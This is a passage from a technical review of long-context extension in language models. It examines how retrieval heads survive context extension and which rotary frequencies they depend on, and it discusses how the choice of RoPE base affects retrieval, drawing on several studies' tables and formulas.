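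*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared methods for extending the context window of Llama-2-7B from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, using the same billion tokens of text. Methods that trained the model further and kept exact attention did better than methods that approximated attention or left the weights unchanged. A variant of NTK-aware scaling that adapts to the length of each input did best. However, Lu and colleagues searched for a good scaling factor for NTK-aware scaling but kept the original settings for position interpolation and YaRN, so the tuning may partly explain its lead. Going beyond 32,000 tokens remained difficult.

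All three methods were still current in 2025, when Mo, Shi and colleagues surveyed the later stages of pretraining in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*. The amount of training used with them varies widely. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 60 billion tokens at a context length of 32,000 and another 60 billion at 128,000, while the largest Llama 3 model was trained on 800 billion tokens in its long-context stage. Heads that still retrieve after a light extension might not do so after one as large as Llama 3's.

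### Scores before and after extension

Wu and colleagues call retrieval heads intrinsic, meaning that pretraining on short inputs already creates them and later training reuses them. To support this, they scored every head in three base models and in a model derived from each, then correlated the scores head by head.

| Base model | Derived model | What changed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-80K | Longer context | 0.84 |
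| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Chat training | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mixtral-8x7B | Several sets of feed-forward units instead of one | 0.91 |

Only the Llama comparison involves context extension. Wu and colleagues also studied Yi-6B and its 200,000-token version, but their published correlations do not include Yi. Mixtral's origin is uncertain because their preprint describes it as a derivative of Mistral-7B-v0.2 and the conference version says v0.1. Since unrelated models show almost no correlation, a correlation of 0.91 makes some common ancestry very likely.

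A more serious problem is that the paper gives a single range of test lengths for all models, 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, although the original Llama-2-7B can handle only 4,096. If the 20 test lengths were evenly spaced, only two, 1,000 and about 3,600 tokens, would fit. The model would fail at the other 18, so no head's average score could be much above 0.1, and hardly any heads would count as retrieval heads. The correlation could still be high, because multiplying all of one model's scores by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. Wu and colleagues may instead have given the original model the quicker test of up to 5,000 tokens that Ecosyste.ms documents.

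The base model's scores can only measure retrieval over about 4,000 tokens. If the extended model's scores cover inputs of up to 50,000 tokens, the correlation of 0.84 is good evidence that heads that copy over short distances also copy over long ones after extension. If both models were tested only on short inputs, the correlation shows only that extension preserved short-range retrieval.

Some heads could also have changed despite the high correlation. The conference version calls the measure Spearman in one sentence and Pearson in the next. Pearson's coefficient depends heavily on the few heads with high scores, so it could reach 0.84 even if many weaker heads changed places. Spearman's compares the ranks of all heads, most of which score at or near zero. If the figure is Pearson's, the scores before extension account for about 71% of the variation in the scores after it. Some of the rest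 may be measurement noise. To estimate how much, Wu and colleagues would have had to test the same model twice with different needles and correlate the two sets of scores.

A derived model starts from its parent's weights, so after light training most heads should behave much as before. The result may therefore reflect how little this training changes heads in general, rather than anything special about retrieval. Measuring how well other properties of the heads survived, such as their induction scores or their attention to the first token, would also help.

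A causal test would be to rank the heads of the original Llama-2-7B on inputs it can handle, mask the top-ranked heads in the 80,000-token version, and test whether that version can still retrieve a needle 50,000 tokens away. Wu and colleagues masked heads in the extended model, but they don't report choosing them by their scores in the base model.

### Attention spreads out over longer inputs

A head can keep its retrieval score and still become much less useful, because the score depends only on which token gets the most attention. If the scaled query-key product is $s$ higher at the right token than at each of $N$ equal competitors, the right token gets $e^s/(e^s+N)$ of the attention. With $s = 8.3$, it gets half when there are 4,096 competitors but only 6% when there are 65,536, though it still ranks first. To get back to half, $s$ would have to rise by a third, to 11.1. A YaRN temperature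 of 0.75 would do this by multiplying every product by 4/3.

Early evidence that such spreading accompanies retrieval failures came from Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*. They studied Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a related model with 3 billion. To see how far each extension method changed the model's attention, they averaged attention over all heads and compared the averages by Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ whose midpoint is $M = (P+Q)/2$, this is

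$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_n P_n \log\frac{P_n}{M_n} + \tfrac12\sum_n Q_n \log\frac{Q_n}{M_n},$$

which is 0 when the two are identical. At 2,048 tokens, they compared each version of Llama-2-7B with the original. At 8,192 tokens, which is beyond the original's range, they compared it with Llama-3, which Meta had trained on longer inputs.

| Compared with | Unmodified RoPE | Position interpolation | YaRN | NTK-aware scaling |
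|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 at 2,048 tokens | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3 at 8,192 tokens | 2.57 | 2.29 | 1.72 | 1.68 |

The divergence between two distributions can't exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with base-2 logarithms, so these figures must be on some other scale, but their order is still informative. At 2,048 tokens, position interpolation changed attention far more than the other two methods did, as we would expect, because it is the only one that slows the fastest pairs. The comparison with Llama-3 is harder to interpret because the two models differ in more than their training length.

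Zhong and colleagues conclude that successful extension methods preserve the original attention patterns. This may be true of the average head but not of retrieval heads, which are so few that their attention could change completely with little effect on the average.

In Lu and colleagues' tests, models with NTK-aware scaling predicted text well up to 128,000 tokens, and models with the other two methods up to about 62,000, but all of them failed to retrieve needles more often as the input grew. Ordinary text is often predictable from nearby words, so a model can still predict it well when distant retrieval fails. However, at least among models trained further with exact attention, those that predicted text better also tended to score higher on long-context tasks.

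To measure how widely attention was spread, Zhong and colleagues used its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_n a_{m,n} \log a_{m,n}.$$

Entropy is 0 when all of a head's attention is on one token and highest when its attention is spread evenly. The needle errors tended to occur at lengths and depths where the average entropy was high. Length can't fully explain this pattern, even though longer inputs raise both entropy and the number of errors, because the pattern also appeared among needles at different depths in inputs of the same length.

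High entropy could be a result of failed retrieval as well as a cause. The measure again averages over heads, so it doesn't show which ones have high entropy. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads mostly attended to the attention sink when the model hallucinated, and a head that gives nearly all its attention to the sink has low entropy. The spread of attention that Zhong and colleagues measured may therefore be in other heads, including those that help prepare the query.

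In their last experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B with NTK-aware scaling on texts of either 4,000 or 32,000 tokens, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on the short texts hardly changed the entropy, but training on the long texts brought it below 5 for most needles in inputs of about 64,000 tokens. Attention spread evenly over an input that long would give 11.1, using natural logarithms. The model trained on long texts also found many more needles, especially in long inputs.

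This shows that the length of the training texts matters, but not why. Training on texts of 32,000 tokens exposes the model to longer distances, new rotary angles and more competing tokens. Lowering the softmax temperature of a version trained on short texts would help separate these causes.

Developers such as DeepSeek later trained their models at the lengths the models are meant to handle, which is consistent with the main result. Work from 2026 qualifies that result by showing that training on very short texts can improve long-context performance in a model whose context window has already been extended.

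### Learning to retrieve from artificial long texts

Long documents with questions and answers are expensive to collect, so developers often train models on artificial ones to lengthen their context windows. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, examined which heads this training affects. The researchers extended the context windows of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. To do this, they raised the rotary base to 6,315,088 for Llama and 59,300 for Mistral, and trained only the attention heads.

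They used three tasks: answering questions from one passage, answering questions that need three facts from different passages, and finding the two documents that support a statement. For each task, they trained separate models on real examples and on several artificial versions. Some versions replaced real names with invented four-character ones, and some replaced the surrounding text with repeated filler about green grass and blue sky. The most artificial version had no natural language in the context. For the three-fact task, its context was a list of dictionaries of random codes, with questions such as "What is the TZAM of the UDPB of the ERQG of KVTJ?" To answer, the model looks up ERQG in the dictionary KVTJ to find the name of a second dictionary, looks up UDPB there to find the name of a third, and looks up TZAM in the third to find the answer.

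These are the F1 scores of Llama-3 on the real tasks:

| Training data | One passage | Three facts | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Random codes | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Best artificial version | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real examples | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

No single recipe worked best on all three tasks. Training Llama-3 on two of the artificial versions of the one-passage task made it perform worse than it did without that training.

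The researchers then compared the heads in each trained model. They counted every head with a retrieval score above zero, a much lower threshold than the 0.1 Wu and colleagues used. For citations, they counted heads that attended to the relevant statement in a document, because the answer is only a document number. On the three-fact task, Llama-3 had 129 such heads after training on real examples and 100 after training on random codes. About 87 heads were in both sets. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 13 heads.

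This overlap supports the idea that the heads exist before extension. Random codes and encyclopedia passages have very little in common, so if training created retrieval heads from nothing, we would not expect it to produce the same ones. The researchers also suspect that pretraining had prepared particular heads for the task, but they did not publish the model's scores from before training, which would have tested this directly.

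They also found that the more of the real-data heads a training set produced, the better the model did on the real task. The rank correlations for Llama-3 were 0.22 for one passage, 0.75 for three facts and 1.00 for citations. For Mistral they were 0.16, 0.40 and 0.82. Each correlation is based on only six to nine training sets. The head counts in the appendix give 0.22 and 0.75 only if the real training set is included as a data point, and that set overlaps completely with itself by definition. Without it, the correlations drop to about −0.1 and 0.6. The correlation for citations stays at 1.00, but is then based on only five training sets.

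The researchers report a stronger relationship when they compare all heads' scores instead of counting shared heads. Even so, models with similar heads often performed very differently. On the one-passage task, a model trained on real questions about who, when and where had 76% of the heads produced by the full real training set, and an F1 score of 0.80. A model trained on an artificial set with invented names in realistic text had 80% of those heads, but an F1 score of only 0.49.

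To find out what the weaker models lacked, the researchers ran the same input through the model trained on real data and copied the outputs of some of its heads into a model trained on artificial data. Copying 71 heads that had positive scores in both models raised the one-passage score of the Llama-3 model trained on random codes from 0.48 to 0.73. Copying the same number of heads that had positive scores only after real training lowered it to 0.43, and copying random heads raised it to 0.50. The model trained on codes evidently had many of the right heads, but they carried less useful information.

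In the 17 Llama-3 comparisons, copying the shared heads gave the best of the three results 11 times and tied for best once. In one of the exceptions, copying random heads raised the score from 0.41 to 0.70, while copying the shared heads raised it only to 0.51. Copying the shared heads lost its advantage when the researchers also trained the feed-forward layers. They suggest that training changes what earlier parts of the model pass to the retrieval heads, so the same head may get a usable query on artificial text and a poor one on real text.

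### Training a model through its retrieval heads

If later training mostly makes existing heads work better, it should be possible to aim the training at them. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, do this with a method they call RetMask:

1. Find the retrieval heads with a needle test on inputs of up to 5,000 tokens.
2. Make a copy of the model with these heads masked.
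3. Give both versions the same ordinary user requests and record their answers.
4. Train the intact model to prefer its own answers to those of the masked copy.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Write $y_w$ for the intact model's answer to a request $x$, $y_l$ for the masked copy's answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before training. The loss for one pair is

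$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from where it started. The loss falls as the intact model's answers become more probable relative to those of the masked copy.

Ma and Okazaki tested the trained models on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an equal number of other heads masked. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on inputs of 128,000 tokens:

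| Task | Before training | Retrieval heads masked | Other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven tasks | 46.40 | 48.68 | 47.19 |
| Artificial recall tests | 95.13 | 95.44 | 96.69 |
| Answering with citations | 3.09 | 5.25 | 3.45 |
| Ranking passages | 13.73 | 18.16 | 11.38 |
| Summarizing | 27.81 | 33.45 | 34.62 |

About a third of the average gain also appears in the control, so only the remaining 1.5 points depend on choosing retrieval heads. The benefit is clearest for citations and ranking. Summaries improved just as much when other heads were masked, and the artificial recall tests had little room for improvement. The gain also depends on a large training set of 294,000 pairs. With about 10,000 pairs, the average rose only to 46.89.

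Qwen3-8B and two Olmo-3 models improved less. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3 did slightly better when random heads were masked. Ma and Okazaki point out that Llama-3.1's retrieval scores are more concentrated, so masking its top heads does more damage and gives a clearer contrast between the two answers. In the other models, the remaining heads can partly compensate. This fits the view that many heads share the copying, though four models is a small sample.

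The requests averaged 64 tokens and the answers 495, yet Llama-3.1's average score rose at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, by 2.1 points at the shortest and 2.3 at the longest. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, found that training Llama-2-7B on 4,000-token texts did little to improve retrieval of distant needles. The results probably differ because Llama-2-7B had never processed long inputs, whereas Llama-3.1 could already handle 128,000 tokens. A model seems to need long texts to adapt to new distances, but once it has adapted, training on short texts can improve how it uses what it retrieves at any distance.

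Training also raised the heads' retrieval scores. The 40 masked heads in Llama-3.1 gained an average of 0.051 and the rest gained 0.001, so training did not noticeably recruit new heads. Ma and Okazaki conclude that the method selectively strengthens the heads it targets. However, if the masked heads averaged about 0.3 before training, raising every head's score by about 18% would produce the same two figures, so the training may not have been selective.

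### Which heads, or how sharply they attend

Light context extension seems to leave the strongest retrieval heads in place. The scores of Llama-2-7B's heads largely carry over to its 80,000-token version, and Llama-3 develops many of the same retrieval heads when trained on very different texts. Heads that Ma and Okazaki found with inputs of at most 5,000 tokens were also useful targets for improving performance at 128,000 tokens. The ranking of weaker heads may well change, and nobody has made a similar head-by-head comparison for a model given hundreds of billions of tokens of long-context training.

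Models with similar retrieval heads differ greatly in performance, so something else must cause the difference. Less concentrated attention is a good candidate, because additional competing tokens dilute attention even if nothing else changes, and training on long texts reduces its spread. Earlier layers may also produce less accurate queries, which would make attention less concentrated by giving the right token a smaller lead over its competitors. Zhong and colleagues averaged over all heads, and retrieval scores record only which token gets the most attention, so neither measure shows how much attention a given retrieval head gives the needle before and after extension. Measuring this in Llama-2-7B and its 80,000-token version, at distances both can handle and then at longer ones, would show whether the heads' attention becomes less concentrated with distance and how much of that concentration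 long-context training restores.

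## Which rotary frequencies retrieval heads depend on, and what raising the base does

A retrieval head's ability to favour a distant token depends partly on its rotary pairs. Each pair adds a term $r_i\cos((m-n)\theta_i+\varphi_i)$ to the query-key product, and a larger base makes every term except the first change more slowly with distance. Raising the base should help retrieval heads if they rely on the slow pairs, but it could harm them if they also need the fast pairs.

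### How far each pair turns

With base $b$ and head dimension $d$, pair $i$ completes a full turn every $2\pi b^{2i/d}$ tokens. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 pairs, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens per turn at a base of 10,000, 2.6 million at 500,000 and 5.1 million at 1,000,000.

Suppose a head has to find a token that may be anywhere in the last 4,096. Training can choose $\varphi_0$ so that pair 0 favours one particular distance. But pair 0 completes a turn about every six tokens, so its term is negative at about half of all distances. For any pair, the average of the cosine over the distances $\delta = 0$ to $M-1$ obeys

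$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\delta=0}^{M-1}\cos(\delta\theta_i+\varphi_i)\right| \le \frac{1}{M\sin(\theta_i/2)} .$$

With $M = 4{,}096$, the limit for pair 0 is about 0.0005, so pair 0 cannot meaningfully favour the target on average, however the model is trained. If the query and key of the slowest pair start out aligned, its cosine averages 0.96 over the same range at a base of 10,000.

A fast-rotating pair of dimensions is useful to a head only when the distance to its target is known. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, prove that for any query and any distance, some key makes attention peak at that distance. A previous-token head can use this because its target is always one token back, but a retrieval head's target may be at any distance.

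If the query and key are aligned, each rotary dimension pair contributes a positive term to the attention score until it has rotated a quarter turn. The number of pairs that rotate less than a quarter turn over a given distance is therefore a rough measure of how much of a head can match content at that distance.

| Base | Pairs that complete a turn within 4,096 tokens | Within a quarter turn over 4,096 tokens | Over 32,768 | Over 131,072 |
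|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 32 | 25 | 15 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 | 27 | 17 | 11 |

Raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 makes a large difference, but doubling it to 1,000,000 adds little. The drawback of a higher base is that fewer pairs rotate quickly. At a base of 10,000, 20 pairs complete a turn within 100 tokens, compared with 14 at 500,000 and 13 at 1,000,000.

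Trained models seem to favour the slow pairs. A pair can add at most the length of its part of the query times the length of its part of the key to the attention score, so Barbero and colleagues measured these lengths in Gemma 7B, averaging over ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, the slow pairs had the greatest lengths on average. The fast pairs were prominent mainly in the first and last layers, in heads that attend to a fixed position such as the previous token. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern, which suggests that rotation causes it. These averages cover all heads, so they don't show which pairs retrieval heads use.

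### Masking dimensions in heads that read the context

In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) tested the argument about fast pairs on a single artificial head, then on real models. The artificial head had to learn 1,000 query-key-value triples. In each trial it received 128 of the keys and values at positions up to 2,048 and had to return the value for a given query. They trained one version with RoPE and one without.

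With RoPE, the fast dimensions of the learned queries and keys ended up with smaller values. Removing them hardly changed the loss, while removing the slow dimensions raised it greatly. The version without RoPE showed neither effect. Properties of language can't explain the result, because the vectors had no meaning and training could set them freely. But the task is the worst case for the fast dimensions, since the distance to the target carries no information.

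For the real models, they first estimated how much each dimension of a query affects a head's output. They gave every dimension $j$ a factor $u_j$ between 0 and 1 and trained the factors to minimise

$$\big\|\text{Attn}(q)-\text{Attn}(q\odot u)\big\|^2+\frac{1}{128}\sum_j u_j ,$$

where $q \odot u$ is the query with each dimension multiplied by its factor. The first term penalises any change in the head's output, and the second penalises every dimension left on. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the factors were on average higher for slower dimensions. The more a head attended to the documents in the prompt, the higher the factors of its 16 slowest dimensions tended to be, though the correlations were modest (0.38, 0.20 and 0.54).

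A dimension can affect a head's output without helping the model answer, so they also masked some query dimensions by setting them to zero and measured accuracy. They did this in heads where more than half the attention from the question and answer went to the instruction and documents, not counting attention to the first token. Each prompt contained 20 documents, one of which held the answer. Each pair has two dimensions, so 32 dimensions are 16 of the 64 pairs. The table also includes GSM8K, whose problems are short.

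| Model and test | Nothing masked | 16 fastest | 32 fastest | 16 slowest | 32 slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, documents | 54.09 | 54.95 | 53.39 | 27.70 | 15.18 |
| OLMo-2-7B, documents | 56.66 | 56.86 | 56.90 | 46.15 | 36.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 58.72 | 61.31 | 56.53 | 19.91 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 59.74 | 59.82 | 59.51 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B, GSM8K | 64.59 | 64.67 | 61.56 | 29.34 | 18.04 |
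| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 81.80 | 80.82 | 72.48 | 6.14 | 0.08 |

The fast-rotating dimensions of these heads contribute almost nothing to answering from documents. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo, masking the 64 fastest dimensions, half of each head, raised accuracy from 78.04 to 80.26. The only notable loss from masking fast dimensions was on GSM8K, where Qwen dropped nine points.

In Llama, masking the slow dimensions did more harm when the answer was farther from the question. Masking the 16 slowest lowered accuracy from 60.49 to 13.82 when the answer was in the first document, but raised it slightly, from 48.59 to 51.98, when the answer was in the last document, next to the question. With the 32 slowest masked, accuracy was 4.07 for the first document and 36.20 for the last. The turning rates would lead us to expect this, because at a base of 500,000, 40 pairs stay within a quarter turn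 over 200 tokens, so a head that has lost its slowest pairs still has others that can match nearby text.

OLMo showed the same pattern, but Qwen did not. With 16 slow dimensions masked, Qwen's accuracy was about 20% wherever the answer was. The GSM8K results also don't fit well with the idea that slow dimensions matter only over long distances. The preprint, which did not include GSM8K, concluded that these dimensions are less important over short distances, but the published version, which added the test, describes them as crucial even there.

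The collapse on GSM8K has at least two possible explanations. One is that written reasoning may depend on retrieval heads, as Wu and colleagues' results on GSM8K suggest. Another is that the masked heads may include many with other functions, because Chiang and Yogatama chose heads by how much they attend to the context, not by whether they copy from it. They don't report how many heads they masked, and they ran no control that masked random dimensions, or the same dimensions in other heads.

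### A dose-response in OLMo-2

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* adds these controls. Bayram hid five-character codes in old books and counted an answer as correct only if it contained the full code. He had already shown, by masking whole heads, that OLMo-2 cannot find the code without its detected retrieval heads. To see which dimensions those heads need, he first masked dimensions in one head at a time. This changed nothing, because the model's recall was perfect to begin with and the other heads made up for the loss, so he masked the same group of dimensions in the 30 highest-scoring heads at once.

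The inputs were 4,096 tokens long with the code in the middle. These are the shares of 200 tests that OLMo-2 answered correctly:

| Dimensions masked per head (of 128) | Slowest | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Exact-match scoring exaggerates the decline, as it does in Lin and colleagues' UUID test. But the random masks were scored the same way, so the gap between 0.175 and 0.98 still shows that the slow dimensions matter much more than average. Bayram's mask of 64 random dimensions would have included about half of the slowest 32, which may explain why recall fell there too.

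Recall stayed at 1.00 in three controls that each masked 16 dimensions. The first masked the fastest 16. The second masked the 16 with the largest query weights, so the slow dimensions do not matter merely because the model gives them large weights. The third masked the slowest 16 in other heads from the same layers.

Masking slow dimensions might also do damage by disturbing a head's use of the attention sink, so that it adds unwanted information to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma that seems to use a slow rotary pair to attend to the first token when it has nothing to read. If this were the main cause, the last control, which masked slow dimensions in other heads, should also have done damage, but in OLMo-2 it did not.

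The slow dimensions more likely matter because they let a head match content while ignoring position, as Barbero and colleagues argue, than because they encode long-range position, as Bayram suggests. They encode hardly any position over the distances Bayram tested. OLMo-2's base is 500,000, so the pairs that make up its 32 slowest dimensions take between 118,000 and 2.6 million tokens to complete a turn. The code was about 2,000 tokens from the question, and the fastest of these pairs turns by 6 degrees over that distance. The query-key terms from these pairs would have been almost the same if the code had been next to the question.

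### How well the result replicates

In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the 16 slowest dimensions of 30 heads lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.31, averaged over three runs. The effect was less specific than in OLMo-2. Masking the same dimensions in other heads lowered recall to 0.92. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 10% on ordinary prose, compared with 0.9% in OLMo-2. At 8,192 tokens, Qwen's recall was 0.22, slightly below the 0.28 from a matching run at 4,096. A decrease is expected from the turning rates, but this result comes from a single run.

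Bayram at first found almost no effect in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but he had masked the slow dimensions in only 30 of the about 100 retrieval heads detected in each. When he masked them in all the detected heads, the loss relative to masking fast dimensions grew from 0.005 to 0.69 in Mistral and from 0.045 to 0.975 in Qwen2.5-14B. Gemma-2-9B, whose heads have 256 dimensions, lost 0.45 when he masked the 32 slowest in every detected head. A null result from a small selection of heads is therefore weak evidence that the slow dimensions don't matter. The larger effect from masking more heads also fits the view that many heads share the copying.

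Bayram's control failed in Mistral. Masking half the detected heads lowered recall by 0.14, but masking the slow dimensions in supposedly unrelated heads lowered it to zero. He then selected heads by his stricter measure, attention from the answer back to the needle. Masking the slow dimensions of those heads removed all recall, and recall in the control returned to 1.00. His quicker detector had evidently missed many of the heads Mistral uses for retrieval.

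The sizes of these effects are unreliable. Two runs of Mistral with nominally the same settings gave losses of 0.14 and 0.205, with recall in the control at 0.00 and 0.585. Two such runs of Qwen2.5-7B gave losses of 0.72 and 0.925. Bayram claims only the direction of the effect, which was the same in all five models. Nobody has repeated the experiments, and most are single runs on one task. He used model weights rounded to 8 bits, which need less memory. In a check on OLMo-2, 86 of the 91 heads found at either precision were found at both. The more serious limit is that nearly all the masking used at most 4,096 tokens, while several of these models can handle far longer inputs.

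Two studies that used different tasks and chose heads in different ways both found that the slow rotary dimensions matter and the fast ones mostly do not. The studies also had only some models in common, so this is reasonably strong evidence, at least at short range.

### Does a larger base mean fewer retrieval heads?

Bayram also counted retrieval heads in four models with different bases, repeating the count with three sets of needles.

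| Model | Base | Retrieval heads in three runs | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42, 36, 33 | 1,024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47, 49, 50 | 1,024 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87, 81, 85 | 1,024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59, 58, 63 | 784 |

The counts don't support the hypothesis being tested, that a larger base prevents retrieval heads from forming. They don't show that a larger base produces more heads either, because Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 also differ in their training data, tokenizer, training length and the way query heads share keys and values. OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 have the same base, yet their counts differ by 31 to 40 heads, much more than the difference between the two Llama models.

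Other evidence also suggests that the base has little effect on the number of retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues' range of 3 to 6% covers both Llama-2-7B, which has a base of 10,000, and Mistral-7B-v0.2, which has a base of 1,000,000.

Bayram's comparison of query weights leads to a similar conclusion. Retrieval heads had smaller query weights than other heads in Qwen and larger ones in OLMo-2, with no reliable difference in either Llama model. The base cannot explain these differences between models, because OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 have the same base. Bayram tested significance by shuffling the labels "retrieval" and "other" within each layer, since heads in the same layer tend to resemble each other. For Llama-2, a test that treated all heads as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007, while shuffling within layers gave 0.43.

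The number of retrieval heads is also a poor measure of what raising the base does. A head passes the threshold if it attends to the needle on inputs of a few thousand tokens, and over that distance nine pairs of dimensions rotate by no more than a quarter turn even with a base of 10,000. A larger base might extend the distance over which retrieval heads work without changing how many there are.

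### A lower limit on the base

Men and colleagues changed only the base, which the comparison between finished models cannot do. In *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024), they begin by asking how much more attention a query gives to a similar key than to a random one. They assume that the components of queries and keys are independent with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a similar key is the query plus some random noise. At distance $\delta$, the average difference between the two products is then

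$$2\sigma^2\sum_{i=0}^{d/2-1}\cos(\delta\theta_i).$$

If the sum is negative, a random token scores higher on average than a matching one. Men and colleagues calculate the smallest base that keeps the sum at or above zero at every distance up to the context length.

| Context length | Smallest base |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27,000 |
| 8,000 | 84,000 |
| 32,000 | 640,000 |
| 128,000 | 7.8 million |
| 1 million | 510 million |

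The slowest pairs contribute cosines near 1, while the cosines of the fast pairs vary between −1 and 1. In a longer input, more pairs turn far enough to behave like fast ones, and there are more distances at which most of their cosines may be negative. The required base therefore grows faster than the context length.

They tested the limit by training Llama-2-7B further on inputs of 32,000 tokens with different bases. Perplexity hardly changed, but accuracy at finding one line in a long list of similar lines fell sharply when the base was below the calculated limit. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very poor retrieval. With a base of 500, the model still predicted text well at 128,000 tokens but could not retrieve information from inputs of only 1,000. The results were similar for Baichuan2-7B.

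The limit also applied to pretraining. A 2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 4,096-token inputs with a base of 100 could retrieve only from about the last 500 tokens. Further training on 32,000-token inputs extended this range much more with a base of 1,000,000 than with 10,000. A 7-billion-parameter model with a base of 10,000 had almost the same range as the 2-billion-parameter model, so a larger model did not make up for a small base.

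Even if small bases expose the model to rotation angles it has not seen in training, avoiding those angles is not enough for retrieval. Men and colleagues compared two ways of setting the speeds that both avoid unfamiliar angles. In one, the sum stayed positive at every distance, and in the other it was negative at 2,554 distances up to 30,000 tokens. At 30,000 tokens, the first version found 27% of the lines and the second found none.

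The exact limits depend on the assumption that every pair has the same weight. If the slow pairs of a retrieval head have most of the weight, as the masking experiments suggest, the fast pairs can hardly make its total negative. A head that used only its slowest pair would reach its limit when that pair had made a quarter turn, which happens at 13,600 tokens with a base of 10,000 and at about 640,000 tokens with a base of 500,000. However, it would have only two dimensions for representing the content to be matched. Men and colleagues note that the limit is not strict, because one layer can move information closer to where a later layer needs it. Llama-2 uses a base of 10,000 for a context of 4,096 tokens, well below the base of 27,000 calculated for that length.

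They left open whether the base can be too large. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) derives an upper limit from numerical precision, because a large enough base makes the slowest rotations too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, Oka and colleagues (2026) report that a larger base improves performance within the training length but worsens it on longer inputs.

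### Does RoPE hinder retrieval?

*RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) disputes the suggestion, from Men and colleagues' results, that a large enough base solves the problem. It proves that as the context grows, a key that scores higher than another at one position has a nearly 50% chance of scoring lower at a different position. Attention also loses its preference for nearby tokens. Du and colleagues argue that raising the base helps a head distinguish tokens but makes it worse at distinguishing positions, and that no base preserves both abilities. In their experiments, using multiple heads and layers did not overcome these limits.

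The proof concerns what happens as length increases without limit, so it doesn't say by itself whether a model fails at 100,000 tokens. Two of its authors returned to the problem with a theory that can use the queries and keys of trained models. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026), they drop the assumption of earlier work that the pairs have similar weights. Suppose a head compares a right and a wrong token. Write $r_i$ for the size of pair $i$'s term in the difference between their scores, and let

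$$U_H = \sqrt{\sum_{i\ \text{fast}} r_i^2}.$$

As the distance varies, the total from the fast pairs behaves roughly like random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $U_H/\sqrt{2}$. If the slow pairs give the right token a steady lead of $U_H$, the noise outweighs that lead at about 8% of distances, and if the lead is twice as large, at about 0.2%. A head with no weight on its fast pairs keeps the right token ahead until its slow pairs rotate too far.

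This makes Du and colleagues' result less worrying for retrieval heads than for attention heads in general. Masking the fast dimensions did not hurt answers from documents. That would be surprising if trained heads relied on them, but it would be expected under the theory if the heads have learned to give fast pairs little weight. The small gains in some cases could come from removing noise.

However, Wu, Du and Peng found that tasks with many similar keys were mainly vulnerable to the opposite problem, failing to tell neighbouring positions apart, while reasoning tasks were more vulnerable to reversals. They measured both weaknesses from stored queries and keys in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then strengthened or weakened the fast-rotating pairs in selected heads according to the task. Across 49 test settings, accuracy improved in 63% for Qwen, by up to 20 points, and in 65% for Llama,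 by up to 25 points.

Those gains are probably too high, because each is the best result from several adjustments, chosen on the same examples used to measure the gain. The classification is also relative, since a task counts as mainly positional if it ranks worse on that weakness than on the other among the 49 settings. A retrieval task can therefore have this label even if reversals cause most of its errors. Still, the finding need not contradict the masking results. In a list of similar entries, a model has to track which value follows which key, and heads other than retrieval heads may use fast pairs to record this.

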